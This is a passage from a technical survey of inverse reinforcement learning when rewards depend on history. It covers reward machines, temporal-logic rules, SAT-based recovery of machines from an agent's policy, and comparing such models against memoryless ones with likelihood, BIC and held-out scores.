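They chose the final machine by the same kind of score, with T at its lowest value. Raising a likelihood to the power 1/T counts each observed action as 1/T of an action. Their coffee experiment used 100 episodes of 100 steps and a final temperature of 300, so up to 10,000 recorded actions counted as about 33. The score can still identify a good machine, but it is no longer the posterior under the Boltzmann model, and differences in score understate the evidence for one machine over another under that model.

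### Results in three gridworlds

Topper and colleagues tested the method in three small gridworlds with an artificial expert that followed the Boltzmann formula. In the first, the expert must reach a recharging station without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off on a towel before recharging. The second is the office world of Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. The third adds a choice between strong coffee, which is worth 2 on delivery, and weak coffee, which is worth 1.

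For each world, they ran the search three times and kept the machine with the best score. They then computed an optimal policy for that machine and measured how much of the true reward the policy collected, averaged over 100 episodes.

| Gridworld | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's reward | Learner's reward | Inferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 episodes of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | lacks the rule against recharging while wet |
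| Coffee | 3 | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 | exactly right |
| Two coffees | 4 | 300 episodes of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 | one wrong transition |

The learner beat the expert in both coffee worlds because the expert was noisy and the learner was not. Its higher score shows that the inferred machine led to good decisions in those worlds, which it could do without being the right machine. In the recharge world, the learner matched the expert even though its machine lacked the rule about drying off, which is why the task needs a record of water and towels. The expert rarely recharged while wet, so the data contained little evidence about this case, and the best route didn't cross any water. If that route crossed water, the learner would have no reason to stop at the towel.

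The score also did not reveal the error in the third world. In the inferred machine, an agent that steps on a decoration while carrying strong coffee ends up with weak coffee, when it should fail. An optimal agent avoids decorations under either machine. Topper and colleagues found both errors by comparing the inferred machines with the true ones, which they knew because they had designed the tasks. An observer who has only an unfamiliar agent's behaviour cannot make this comparison.

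These experiments also do not test whether an agent's reward is Markovian. Topper and colleagues fixed n at the number of nodes in the true machine, so the search never compared a machine with one node against a machine with several. Their prior would not have supported that comparison either. They describe it as unnormalized, which doesn't matter when all candidates have the same size, because only ratios matter. But their search excludes machines that have unreachable nodes or never give a reward, and the share of candidates this removes depends on n. The prior would also penalize a one-node machine for transitions that can only return to the same node, by a factor of 0.6³, or about 0.22, with three labels. Topper and colleagues leave learning n from the data to future work.

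### Rules that a trajectory satisfies or breaks

The recharge world comes from earlier work on a simpler kind of history-dependent reward, which pays 1 if the whole trajectory satisfies a rule and 0 if it doesn't. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, derived a likelihood for such rules that requires no Q-values. Let q be the demonstrator's success rate under a rule φ, and let q₀ be the success rate of an agent that acts at random. Of all the distributions over trajectories with success rate q, they choose the one closest to random behaviour, as the principle of maximum entropy recommends. The probability of a trajectory ξ is then its probability under random actions, multiplied by

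- q / q₀ if ξ satisfies φ;
- (1 − q) / (1 − q₀) if it does not.

If the demonstrator succeeds in a share q of N demonstrations, the log-likelihood of the rule, compared with random action, is

N [ q ln(q / q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)) ].

This is N times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. A rule and its opposite get the same value, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance.

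If random actions satisfy a rule half the time, five demonstrations that all satisfy it are 32 times as probable under the rule as under random action. If random actions satisfy it only 1% of the time, the demonstrations are ten billion times as probable under the rule. Among the rules that every demonstration satisfies, the method therefore prefers the one that random actions are least likely to satisfy. Without further limits, it would choose the rule "follow one of these five trajectories exactly", which fits the demonstrations perfectly but does not explain them. An unrestricted history-dependent reward has the same problem, and the solution in both cases is to restrict the candidates.

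Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues restricted the candidates to 930 rules, built from four tile colours and the operators "historically", "once" and "since". They gave the learner two requirements in advance, that the robot must recharge and that it must avoid lava, and five demonstrations from which to infer the remaining one. The algorithm uses the fact that some rules imply others. If a stricter and a looser rule hold in exactly the same demonstrations, the stricter one must score at least as high, so the algorithm can skip the looser one. It computed the random success rate for only 172 rules and found the intended requirement in about 95 seconds. The requirement was that if a robot on a recharging tile has ever been in water, it must have visited a drying tile since it was last wet. Topper and colleagues considered this method as a baseline but judged it too slow for their problem, where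 millions of candidate machines would produce trillions of pairs to compare.

### Allowing for bad luck

Because the formula depends only on whether each demonstration succeeds, it treats an agent that aims at the right tile and slips the same as one that never tried. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) models the demonstrator as a maximum-entropy agent that controls its actions but not their outcomes. The soft Q-values follow the earlier recursion without discounting, but they depend on the whole history, and the only reward is a number θ at the end of a trajectory that satisfies the rule. For each rule, the algorithm adjusts θ until the modelled agent's success rate matches the demonstrator's.

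A naive computation of this recursion visits every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with episode length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge histories from which the same continuations satisfy the rule, and skip choices that no longer affect the outcome. The resulting diagram grows only linearly with episode length, because a finite automaton can track everything about the past that affects whether the rule will be satisfied.

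They illustrate the difference with one failed demonstration, in which wind blows an agent off course as it heads for a yellow tile. Under the new model, the true rule, "reach yellow while avoiding red", was more than three times as likely as either half of the rule alone or random action. Under the older model, it was the least likely of all.

A second experiment used six demonstrations of the full recharge task, with a limit of ten steps. One of the six failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia computed the log-likelihood of each combination of the task's three requirements, relative to random action:

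| Rule | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three requirements | 27 |

Adding the requirement about drying off to "recharge and avoid lava" raises the log-likelihood from 4 to 27, which makes the demonstrations about ten billion times as probable. This is strong evidence for including the requirement. It is weaker evidence against a Markovian reward, because every rule in the table concerns the whole trajectory. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia did not fit a reward that depends only on the current tile, which might have explained part of the agent's detour by giving the drying tiles some value.

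The table also covers only rules that the experimenters chose. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open which rules to score and what prior to give them, though they consider a good prior essential to avoid overfitting. The follow-up *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) addresses the first question by reducing the search to a series of standard problems, such as finding a small automaton that agrees with labelled examples.

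Rules of this kind can't express how much an agent wants something. Replacing the rewards 0 and 1 with almost any other pair of numbers leaves the fitted policy unchanged, because the success rate determines θ. A single rule therefore can't represent the preference for strong coffee over weak that Topper and colleagues recovered.

### Simplicity scores for temporal-logic formulas

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) rank rules without computing a likelihood. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, they look for formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "always p" and "eventually q", and judge each by how well it explains the behaviour and how complex it is.

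*LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues, 2023) combines the two criteria in one score. A formula must hold in every positive example and fail in every negative one, though there may be no negative examples. Formulas that pass score higher when all their parts help to explain the examples, and each additional operator multiplies the score by 0.8. If p holds throughout an example and q never does, "always p" scores 2.5 times as high as "always p or q".

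Afzal and colleagues tested the method on 10 × 10 grids, with up to 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples for each formula. They computed the best policy for each inferred formula and compared its value with that of the best policy for the true formula. The average error was 0.031 for their most thorough search and 0.112 for an existing tool given the same amount of data.

The examples came from an agent that chose randomly among the moves allowed by an automaton for the true formula. The experiment therefore tests how well the method recovers a rule from sequences that obey it, not whether it can infer an objective from the choices of an agent that pursues one. The score is also not a probability of the observed actions, so an observer cannot compare it with the likelihood of a Markovian reward.

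### How badly memoryless rewards do

Topper and colleagues relied on *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) for the claim that ordinary IRL does poorly when the true reward depends on history, and did not fit a Markovian reward to their own data. In that paper's experiments, a simulated aircraft had to visit regions of a map in a prescribed order. The hardest task was to visit region types 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and any other order meant failure.

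Memarian and colleagues' learner queries a demonstrator by proposing a sequence of regions. The demonstrator tries it, and the environment reports whether the task is complete. L* builds an automaton from the answers, and a neural network then learns a reward on the product of the map and the automaton by maximum-entropy IRL. If the resulting policy succeeds too rarely, the algorithm looks for a sequence that the automaton misclassifies and starts another round. The algorithm found a correct automaton for all three tasks within three rounds.

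On ten new maps, its policies completed the first task 95% of the time and the third 96% of the time. A memoryless version of the same kind of IRL succeeded in 0.2%, 2% and 0.3% of attempts at the three tasks. This gap follows largely from the design of the tasks, since a stationary policy cannot act differently on its first and second visits to a place. Memarian and colleagues measured whether the learned policy completes the task, but did not report how probable each reward made the demonstrations. As Topper and colleagues point out, the answers to the queries also reveal something about the reward, so the high success rates don't show what a learner can infer from behaviour alone.

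A third method in the comparison shows that whether a Markovian reward succeeds can depend on what the state records. It added four bits of memory to the state, one for each type of region, to record whether the aircraft had visited that type. With these bits, IRL with a Markovian reward succeeded 93% of the time on the first task and 89% on the second, but only 11% on the third, because the bits cannot distinguish one visit to a region of type 0 from two. From the first two tasks alone, one could reasonably conclude that a Markovian reward on a slightly larger state was enough.

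Memoryless policies perform less badly where mistakes do little harm. In the coffee corridor, an agent that tosses a fair coin in the hallway and always walks back from either end eventually delivers the coffee. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 0.57, the highest of any stationary policy on the three cells, while the optimal agent earns 0.81. So a memoryless model can earn 70% of the optimal return on a task whose reward depends on history, and a low success rate reflects how much harm a wrong turn does as well as whether the reward is Markovian.

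Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in the office world without queries. Two memoryless methods learned to reach a single location but failed at delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both and patrolling four places in order. Their method, which first learns an automaton from the demonstrations and then fits rewards to its nodes, succeeded at all of these tasks. On a simulated robot arm, it mastered three of four tasks. It did worse than the memoryless baselines on the fourth, which requires seven nodes, and Saqur and colleagues suspect that it had learned the wrong automaton.

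Their search builds an automaton from nodes that narrow down which label will appear next. It can therefore add a node for anything that makes the demonstrator's next label more predictable, including a habit unrelated to the demonstrator's reward. In Topper and colleagues' method, by contrast, distinguishing between more histories improves the fit only if it changes the Q-values in a way that matches the agent's choices.

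### Completing a machine drawn by hand

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022), an engineer specifies the machine's nodes and transitions but leaves some of the rewards blank. Transitions can depend on counts of events, such as how often the agent has opened a door, so these machines can express some rewards that ordinary reward machines cannot. The algorithm trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's trajectories from a learning agent's, and fits the missing rewards to the network's output.

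Zhou and Li tested this on three puzzles with keys and locked doors, using ten demonstrations for each. Agents trained with the completed machines learned faster than agents rewarded only for finishing, and even one demonstration was enough for good performance. The machines also helped agents in larger versions of the puzzles. In two of the puzzles, however, the method worked only when the engineer also constrained the blanks. Constraining their signs was sufficient, so the engineer had to specify which events were good and which were bad, and the method then inferred how much each was worth from the demonstrations.

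## Recovering a reward machine from differences in the policy

Zhou and Li's method needs an engineer to specify the machine's structure before it can infer the rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* infers the nodes, transitions and rewards from the agent's policy, given the environment's transition probabilities and the labels. It searches for histories after which the agent acts differently in the same state, rather than scoring complete machines by likelihood. It then looks for the smallest machine in which those histories lead to different nodes, and infers the rewards last.

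### A policy indexed by label history

Because the machine's nodes are hidden, Shehab and colleagues describe behaviour with a "prefix tree policy", which gives the probability of each action given the current state s and the sequence σ of labels so far. Label sequences form a tree because each one branches into its possible continuations. The policy covers only the combinations of s and σ that the environment can produce, and its depth is the length of the longest label sequence it includes.

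In the coffee corridor, let h stand for the hallway's empty label and count the starting cell as the first label. The maximum-entropy agent with λ = 0.1 then behaves as follows in the hallway:

| Label history | What has happened | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|
| h | the agent has just started | 0.71 |
| hoh | it has been to the office and back | 0.71 |
| hch | it has fetched coffee and come back | 0.22 |

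The pairs (h, hch) and (hoh, hch) are negative examples, so the two histories in each pair must lead to different nodes. The probabilities after h and hoh are equal, but this does not prove that h and hoh lead to the same node, because two different nodes could produce the same behaviour in the hallway.

### Turning negative examples into constraints

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. Shehab and colleagues give it a variable b_ikj for every pair of nodes i and j and every label k, which is true if label k takes the machine from node i to node j. With four nodes and four labels, there are 64 variables. The basic condition is that each node has exactly one successor for each label.

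The variables for label k form a matrix B_k, with a 1 in row i and column j if k leads from node i to node j. A vector with a single 1 marks the machine's current node and starts as (1, 0, …, 0). Reading label k multiplies this vector by the transpose of B_k, so after a whole history the position of the 1 shows which node the machine has reached. Each negative example then becomes a constraint that the final vectors for its two histories have their 1s in different positions.

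For a coffee machine with two nodes, "no coffee yet" and "coffee in hand", the matrices for h and c are

B_h = [1 0; 0 1] and B_c = [0 1; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The history h gives (1, 0) and hch gives (0, 1), so the condition holds. A machine with one node gives every history the same vector, so it fails exactly when the policy contains at least one negative example.

The observer can also require the machine to be non-stuttering, meaning that once a label has led the machine into a node, repeating that label leaves it there. The observer can then ignore negative examples that differ from shorter ones only by repeated labels. This condition is appropriate when the time the agent spends in a place doesn't matter, but not for a task such as waiting in a room for two steps.

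### The smallest machine

The algorithm first uses the solver to search for a machine with one node. If none meets the conditions, it tries two nodes, then three, and so on. The true machine meets all the conditions, so the search must succeed by the time it reaches u_max, the observer's upper bound on the number of nodes.

The recovered reward machine may differ from the true one. Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in a labelled environment if the maximum-entropy agents that pursue their rewards have the same prefix tree policy. A machine is minimal if no policy-equivalent machine has fewer nodes. Two machines that always give the same rewards for the same labels are policy-equivalent, but machines that give different rewards can be too. For machines with a single node, the definition of policy equivalence reduces to the usual one for Markovian rewards.

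The coffee machine has three nodes, but the minimal machine for the corridor has two. The episode ends at delivery, so the agent makes no choices at the node "delivered", and no negative example can separate it from the others. With the non-stuttering condition, the negative examples (h, hch) and (hoh, hch) determine every transition of the two-node machine except the one that follows delivery, which has no effect on behaviour.

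### Finding the reward values

The solver outputs a graph of nodes and transitions, without rewards. Each node has the action probabilities that the observer recorded after the histories leading to it. The product of this graph and the environment is an ordinary MDP with a known stationary policy, so finding its rewards is a standard IRL problem.

For maximum-entropy agents with a fixed number of steps, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, state a formula, originally due to Cao and colleagues, for all the rewards that lead to a given policy. In a product MDP without a time limit, its counterpart is

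r(s, u, a) = λ log π(a | s, u) + V(s, u) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, u′),

where u′ is the node that the machine enters on reading L(s′). Any function V gives a valid reward, and V is then the agent's soft value function for that reward. Setting V to zero gives λ log π, the reward that fits any policy.

A reward machine cannot assign arbitrary rewards to actions, so Shehab and colleagues require the reward to depend only on the current node and the next label. This turns the formula into a system of linear equations. They solve it with a method from *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Here, each combination of node and label has its own feature. If no reward of this form leads to the observed policy, the equations have no solution.

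### How much history is enough

A policy of finite depth might omit later changes in behaviour. Shehab and colleagues prove that if the true machine has at most u_max nodes, a depth of |S| · u_max² is sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states. The machine that the algorithm finds at this depth is policy-equivalent to the true one for histories of any length.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the inferred machine satisfies every negative example up to this depth but violates a longer one, (σ, σ′). Then σ and σ′ lead to the same node of the inferred machine, although the agent acts differently after them in some state s*. If we run the true and inferred machines in parallel while the agent moves through the environment and produces σ, each step has an environment state, a node of the true machine and a node of the inferred machine, which allows at most |S| · u_max² combinations.

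If σ is longer than this, some combination must occur twice. Removing the steps between the two occurrences does not change the state or the two nodes where the history ends. Repeating this until no combination occurs twice leaves a history of at most |S| · u_max² labels. The same procedure shortens σ′. Because the true nodes have not changed, the agent still acts differently after the two shortened histories, so they form a negative example within the recorded depth. But both still end at the same node of the inferred machine, which contradicts the assumption that the machine satisfied every negative example up to that depth.

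The number of nodes is squared because a shortened history must end in the same node as the original in both the true and the inferred machine. Removing cycles while tracking only the true machine would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, but the history might end in a different inferred node. In the corridor, a bound of two nodes gives a sufficient depth of 3 × 2² = 12, although histories of three labels already determine every transition that matters.

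### The patrol task

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a patrol task from the original work on reward machines. The agent must visit four rooms in a 4 × 4 grid, A, B, C and D, in that order. It moves in four directions and occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell. The machine has four nodes and the grid has 16 cells, so the theorem guarantees success at a depth of 16 × 4² = 256. Four labels allow up to 4²⁵⁶ (about 10¹⁵⁴) histories of this length, so no observer could record the policy to that depth.

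A depth of 6 was enough. To check for other solutions, Shehab and colleagues had the solver find a machine, added a condition that excluded it, and repeated this until no solutions remained. The solver found six machines, all identical to the true one apart from the numbering of their nodes. The first node is fixed, and the other three can be numbered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways.

Shehab and colleagues then put hallways between the rooms of a smaller, 3 × 3 grid. This lengthened the shortest label history that reaches the fourth node from ABC to AHBHC, where H is the hallway label. They used a depth of 9 and again recovered the machine up to the numbering of its nodes. The smaller grid lowers the theoretical bound, but the hallways make the agent take longer to show every stage of its task.

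| Experiment | Cells | Sufficient depth by the theorem | Depth used | Negative examples | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 256 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 s |
| Patrol, non-stuttering | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Patrol with hallways, non-stuttering | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |

An observer who does not know the true machine can use the same check. If all the solutions at some depth are policy-equivalent, a deeper record would not change the result. The check is only as reliable as the bound on the number of nodes. An observer who thinks the patrol machine might have five nodes must also compare all the five-node solutions. The solutions also don't always agree so well. In a block-stacking task with a bound of four nodes, more than 1,000 machines met the conditions.

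### Structure without optimality

The solver's conditions compare the agent's behaviour after different histories. They contain no rewards or Q-values, and they don't assume that the agent is optimal. The proof about depth assumes only that the policy depends on history through some machine that reads the labels and has at most u_max nodes. The graph therefore describes how the agent's behaviour depends on history, but does not yet explain why.

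Suppose an agent in the corridor has no goal and moves indefinitely, repeating its previous move with probability 0.6. It begins as though it had just moved left. In the hallway, it goes left with probability 0.6 after hoh and 0.4 after hch. The sequences hoh and hch are therefore a negative example, so the algorithm rejects a one-node machine and finds one with two nodes, which record which end the agent visited last.

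The reward equations are the first step that assumes an optimal agent, but solving them does not reveal the habit in this case. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, one solution gives a reward of 0.041 when the agent reaches the end opposite the one it last visited, −0.077 whenever it enters the hallway, and 0 otherwise. A maximum-entropy agent with this reward machine would behave exactly like the agent with the habit.

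The corridor is too small for the equations to be a serious test. Its four reachable pairs of cell and node, with two actions in each, give eight equations in ten unknowns (four values of V and six rewards). The patrol task has 48 reachable pairs and four actions, which give 192 equations in 64 unknowns (48 values and 16 rewards). Few policies would satisfy all of those equations by accident, so a solution there is better evidence that the agent pursues a reward of this form.

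### Learning from a finite number of demonstrations

So far the observer has known the action probabilities exactly. With recorded demonstrations, the observer must estimate them from how often the agent took each action in a given state after a given history. Estimates for the same state after two different histories will almost always differ a little, even if the agent ignores history. Shehab and colleagues therefore count a pair of histories as a negative example only if the difference exceeds a confidence bound.

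Such a bound follows from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. It concerns the L1 distance between two sets of probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences and is at most 2. If the agent has m actions and the observer has recorded n visits, the estimated probabilities lie at an L1 distance of ε or more from the true ones with probability at most

(2^m − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

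Let α be the threshold, the largest acceptable probability of declaring a difference where none exists. Allowing each of the two estimates a probability of α/2 gives a margin of error of

ε(n) = √[ (2/n) ln( 2(2^m − 2) / α ) ].

If the agent's policy were the same after both histories, the probability that the estimates differ by more than the sum of their margins would be at most α.

Suppose there are four actions, the threshold is 0.001, and the estimated policies differ by 0.8. Each margin must then be below 0.4, which requires 2 ln(28,000) / 0.4² ≈ 128 visits to the same state after each history. A difference half as large would require four times as many visits. The coffee agent in the corridor has only two actions and its policies differ by 0.98, so about 70 visits after each history would be enough.

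These numbers are conservative. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) derives tighter inequalities, and the improvement is largest when there are many possible outcomes. An ordinary significance test can also need far fewer visits. If an agent goes left 70% of the time after one history and 30% after another, and otherwise goes right, the L1 difference is again 0.8, but a two-sample z-test reaches a threshold of 0.001 with about 34 visits after each history.

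Shehab and colleagues measured the effect of sample size in a task where the agent must arrange three blocks into three configurations in a set order. Each simulated demonstration had 20 steps, and the threshold was 0.05.

| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Machines that satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 456 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
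| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

The last two machines are both the true machine, with its nodes numbered in the two possible ways. With 5,000 demonstrations, an incorrect machine with one wrong transition also remained. In that machine, rebuilding the first configuration after the second moves the task back a stage. Ruling it out took far more data than reducing the candidates from 24 to 4.

In a second version of the task, the agent had to avoid a forbidden configuration. Even a million demonstrations did not eliminate a rival machine that ignores the forbidden configuration if the agent has already built the first configuration. Shehab and colleagues identified a negative example that would rule it out, but the agent rarely produces the required history because it acts at random after visiting the forbidden configuration. More data of the same kind can therefore be an inefficient way to determine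 a particular transition.

### Many comparisons at once

A threshold of 0.001 applies to a single comparison, but the method makes many. If the observer has recorded 1,000 histories that end in the same state, they form 499,500 pairs. Even if the agent ignored history, the bound would allow about 500 mistaken negative examples on average. Any one of them would rule out a one-node machine, so a large enough data set could make almost any agent's behaviour appear to depend on history.

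Requiring stronger evidence solves this with moderately more data. All the pairs use the same 1,000 estimates, so only those estimates need to be reliable. If each exceeds its margin with probability at most 0.001/1,000, then all the comparisons are valid together with probability at least 0.999. In the example with four actions and a difference of 0.8, this raises the required number of visits from 128 to 206 per history. Collecting that many visits after every history is the greater difficulty, because each additional label multiplies the number of histories and leaves fewer visits for each.

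Some false negative examples may still remain, and an ordinary SAT solver must satisfy them all. It may then add nodes to fit a coincidence or find no machine within the bound. Shehab and colleagues instead use a MAX-SAT solver, which looks for a machine that satisfies as many conditions as possible and can discard negative examples that conflict with the rest. They also applied the method to a simulated robot arm and to records of mice in a maze.

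This tolerance makes it harder to decide between one node and several. A one-node machine violates every negative example, so a machine with more nodes can't violate more of them. Having fewer violations is therefore not enough to justify an extra node. The observer must also check whether there are more negative examples than the threshold would produce by chance. This check needs care because one unlucky estimate can create false negative examples in many pairs.

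### Learning the labels and choosing the histories

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* learns the labels as well as the machine. It indexes the policy by the sequence of visited states, so a negative example is a pair of state histories, and it adds solver variables that assign a label to each state. The observer does not need to know the number of labels, since there are at most as many labels as states. The same depth, |S| · u_max², is sufficient, and the proof again removes cycles from two machines that run in parallel.

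In the patrol task, the solver recovered both the machine and the division of the grid into rooms from a policy of depth 9. It found 36 solutions, one for each combination of the six ways to number the nodes and the six ways to name the labels. The result was the same when the rooms had irregular shapes. However, there are far more state histories than label histories. At depth 9 there were 382,000 state histories, which formed 414 million negative examples and took up about 25 gigabytes. The solver received only a random sample of these, 5,000 for each final state.

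Most long histories add no information. A history whose last few steps leave the true machine in the same node cannot produce a new negative example. The 2026 method therefore starts with a shallow policy and a set of machines that fit it, then queries the agent's policy on selected longer histories. It prioritizes pairs of histories that reach the same node in half of the candidate machines and different nodes in the other half.

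If the agent acts differently after the two histories, the observer can discard every candidate in which both histories lead to the same node. If the agent acts the same, the observer can't discard any candidates, because different nodes may produce the same behaviour. The algorithm adds the new negative examples to the solver's conditions, extends the histories by one step and repeats.

For the patrol task, the search began at depth 6 with 1,152 candidates and could query 250 pairs at each further step. When it used a sample of 200 candidates to choose the pairs, only renamings of the true machine remained by depth 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. With a sample of 100, this happened in 83.3% of trials. When it chose pairs at random, an average of 378 candidates still remained at depth 13.

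| Patrol task | All histories | Selected histories |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest depth | 9 | 13 |
| State histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The second task was to travel back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. At depth 3, more than 150,000 machines fitted the policy, and the experimenters kept 10,000 of them. When a sample of 100 candidates guided the choice of pairs, all 15 trials reached the true machine by depth 12. Random pairs produced no useful constraints even by depth 20.

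These experiments gave the algorithm the agent's exact action probabilities after every history it queried. The paper leaves a version for finite data to future work. An observer who had to estimate the probabilities would need to run the agent through each chosen history many times. At 128 visits per history, 250 pairs of histories would require 64,000 visits for each additional step of depth.

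## Comparing how well the two kinds of model fit

An observer who cannot query the agent has to decide from a fixed record of its behaviour whether a history-dependent model justifies its extra complexity. The usual approach is to fit both kinds of model, compare their log-likelihoods and penalize the model with more free parameters.

### Why the larger class never fits worse

A reward machine with several nodes can represent any Markovian reward by assigning the same rewards at every node. The history-dependent class therefore includes every Markovian model, so the best history-dependent model fits a given record at least as well as the best Markovian one.

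Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014) show in *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* how misleading a higher log-likelihood can be. They studied Markov chains of order k, in which the next click on a website depends on the last k pages. As a check, they generated random clicks among 26 states, so that past clicks could not help to predict the next one. The log-likelihood still rose with every increase in order. A first-order chain on 26 states has 650 free parameters and a third-order chain has 439,400, many of which can fit chance patterns in the data.

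In the coffee corridor, suppose the observer has recorded 200 visits to the hallway, half of them with coffee. The agent heads right, towards the office, on 90 of the 100 visits with coffee and on 20 of the 100 without. A memoryless model has a single probability of going right, and the best value is 110/200 = 0.55. Its log-likelihood is

110 ln 0.55 + 90 ln 0.45 ≈ −137.6.

A model with separate probabilities for the two situations reaches

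90 ln 0.9 + 10 ln 0.1 + 20 ln 0.2 + 80 ln 0.8 ≈ −82.5.

The extra parameter raises the log-likelihood by 55.1. A likelihood-ratio test compares twice this gain with a chi-squared distribution, here with one degree of freedom. If the memoryless model were true, the probability of a gain at least this large would be about 10⁻²⁵.

### Penalties for complexity

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts ½ ln n from the log-likelihood for each free parameter, where n is the number of observations. For 200 visits this penalty is 2.6, so BIC easily favours the history-dependent model. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts only 1 per parameter, so the two can disagree when the effect is small. If the agent had gone right on 56 visits with coffee and 44 without, the log-likelihood gain would be 1.4, and AIC would favour the history-dependent model while BIC would favour the memoryless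 one. Singer and colleagues note that AIC can overestimate the order of a chain however much data there is. BIC finds the true order given enough data, but does poorly on small samples.

Held-out likelihood compares the models without counting their parameters. The observer fits each model to some of the episodes and computes its log-likelihood on the rest, which penalizes parameters that fit chance patterns in the first set. Each episode should go entirely into one set, because steps in the same episode share a history. If new visits to the hallway resemble the old ones, the history-dependent model's log-likelihood will be about 0.28 nats higher per visit, so it will give the agent's actual moves about 1.3 times the probability on average.

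The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over a prior on the parameters. A model with many parameters spreads its probability over many possible records, so it assigns less to the one that occurred. With uniform priors on the probabilities in the corridor, the log marginal likelihoods are −140.1 and −87.4. The difference of 52.6 is close to BIC's 52.4, as expected, because BIC approximates the marginal likelihood.

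Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log marginal likelihood is a sum of average held-out scores, one for each possible size of the held-out set. Some of these scores come from models trained on almost no data, which makes the total sensitive to the prior. In their example, 100 data points come from a straight line with noise. When the prior on the slope has a variance of 1, the marginal likelihood is correctly higher for a line than for a constant. When the variance is 10,000, the constant has the higher log marginal likelihood, −158.8 against −160.8 for the line. The line scores higher again if only predictions made after training on at least 10% of the data are counted.

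Vague priors on rewards have the same effect. Making the prior ten times wider lowers a model's log marginal likelihood by about 2.3 for each parameter. That hardly matters for one extra parameter, but a machine with 25 extra reward values would lose 58, more than the gain in the corridor. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) also describes cases in which the model with the highest marginal likelihood does not generalize best.

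Another problem with using BIC for reward functions is that it assumes every parameter affects the likelihood. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, explain that its penalty is generally wrong for models that violate this kind of condition, such as mixtures with an unknown number of components. A reward machine with a superfluous node is similar, since the node's rewards may not affect behaviour. Even a Markovian reward has redundant parameters. In the corridor, three cells and two moves allow six rewards, but a stationary policy has only three free probabilities. Held-out likelihood doesn't require a parameter count.

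### A competitor without a reward

The corridor record shows that the agent's choice in the hallway depends on whether it has fetched coffee. The agent's reward may not depend on this, because the winning model is just a table of two probabilities and contains no reward. An agent could follow such a table out of habit or because it was trained to copy another agent.

A fair comparison therefore needs a third model, a history-dependent policy that is not derived from a reward. An unrestricted history-dependent reward cannot fit data from the same environment better than this policy does, because the reward λ log π reproduces any such policy π.

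A restricted reward can fit the behaviour better than the table. For the coffee machine from the original task, with a reward of 1 for delivery and γ = 0.9, the best fit when only the maximum-entropy agent's λ varies is λ ≈ 0.078. The agent then goes right with probability 0.88 when it has coffee and 0.18 when it doesn't.

| Model of the choices in the hallway | Fitted parameters | Log-likelihood | After BIC penalty |
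|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | 1 | −137.6 | −140.3 |
| Two probabilities, no reward | 2 | −82.5 | −87.8 |
| Unrestricted history-dependent reward | 2 | −82.5 | −87.8 |
| Coffee machine, λ fitted | 1 | −82.8 | −85.4 |
| Coffee machine, λ fixed at 0.1 | 0 | −89.6 | −89.6 |

(The unrestricted reward has more than two values, but the table counts only the two probabilities that they determine.)

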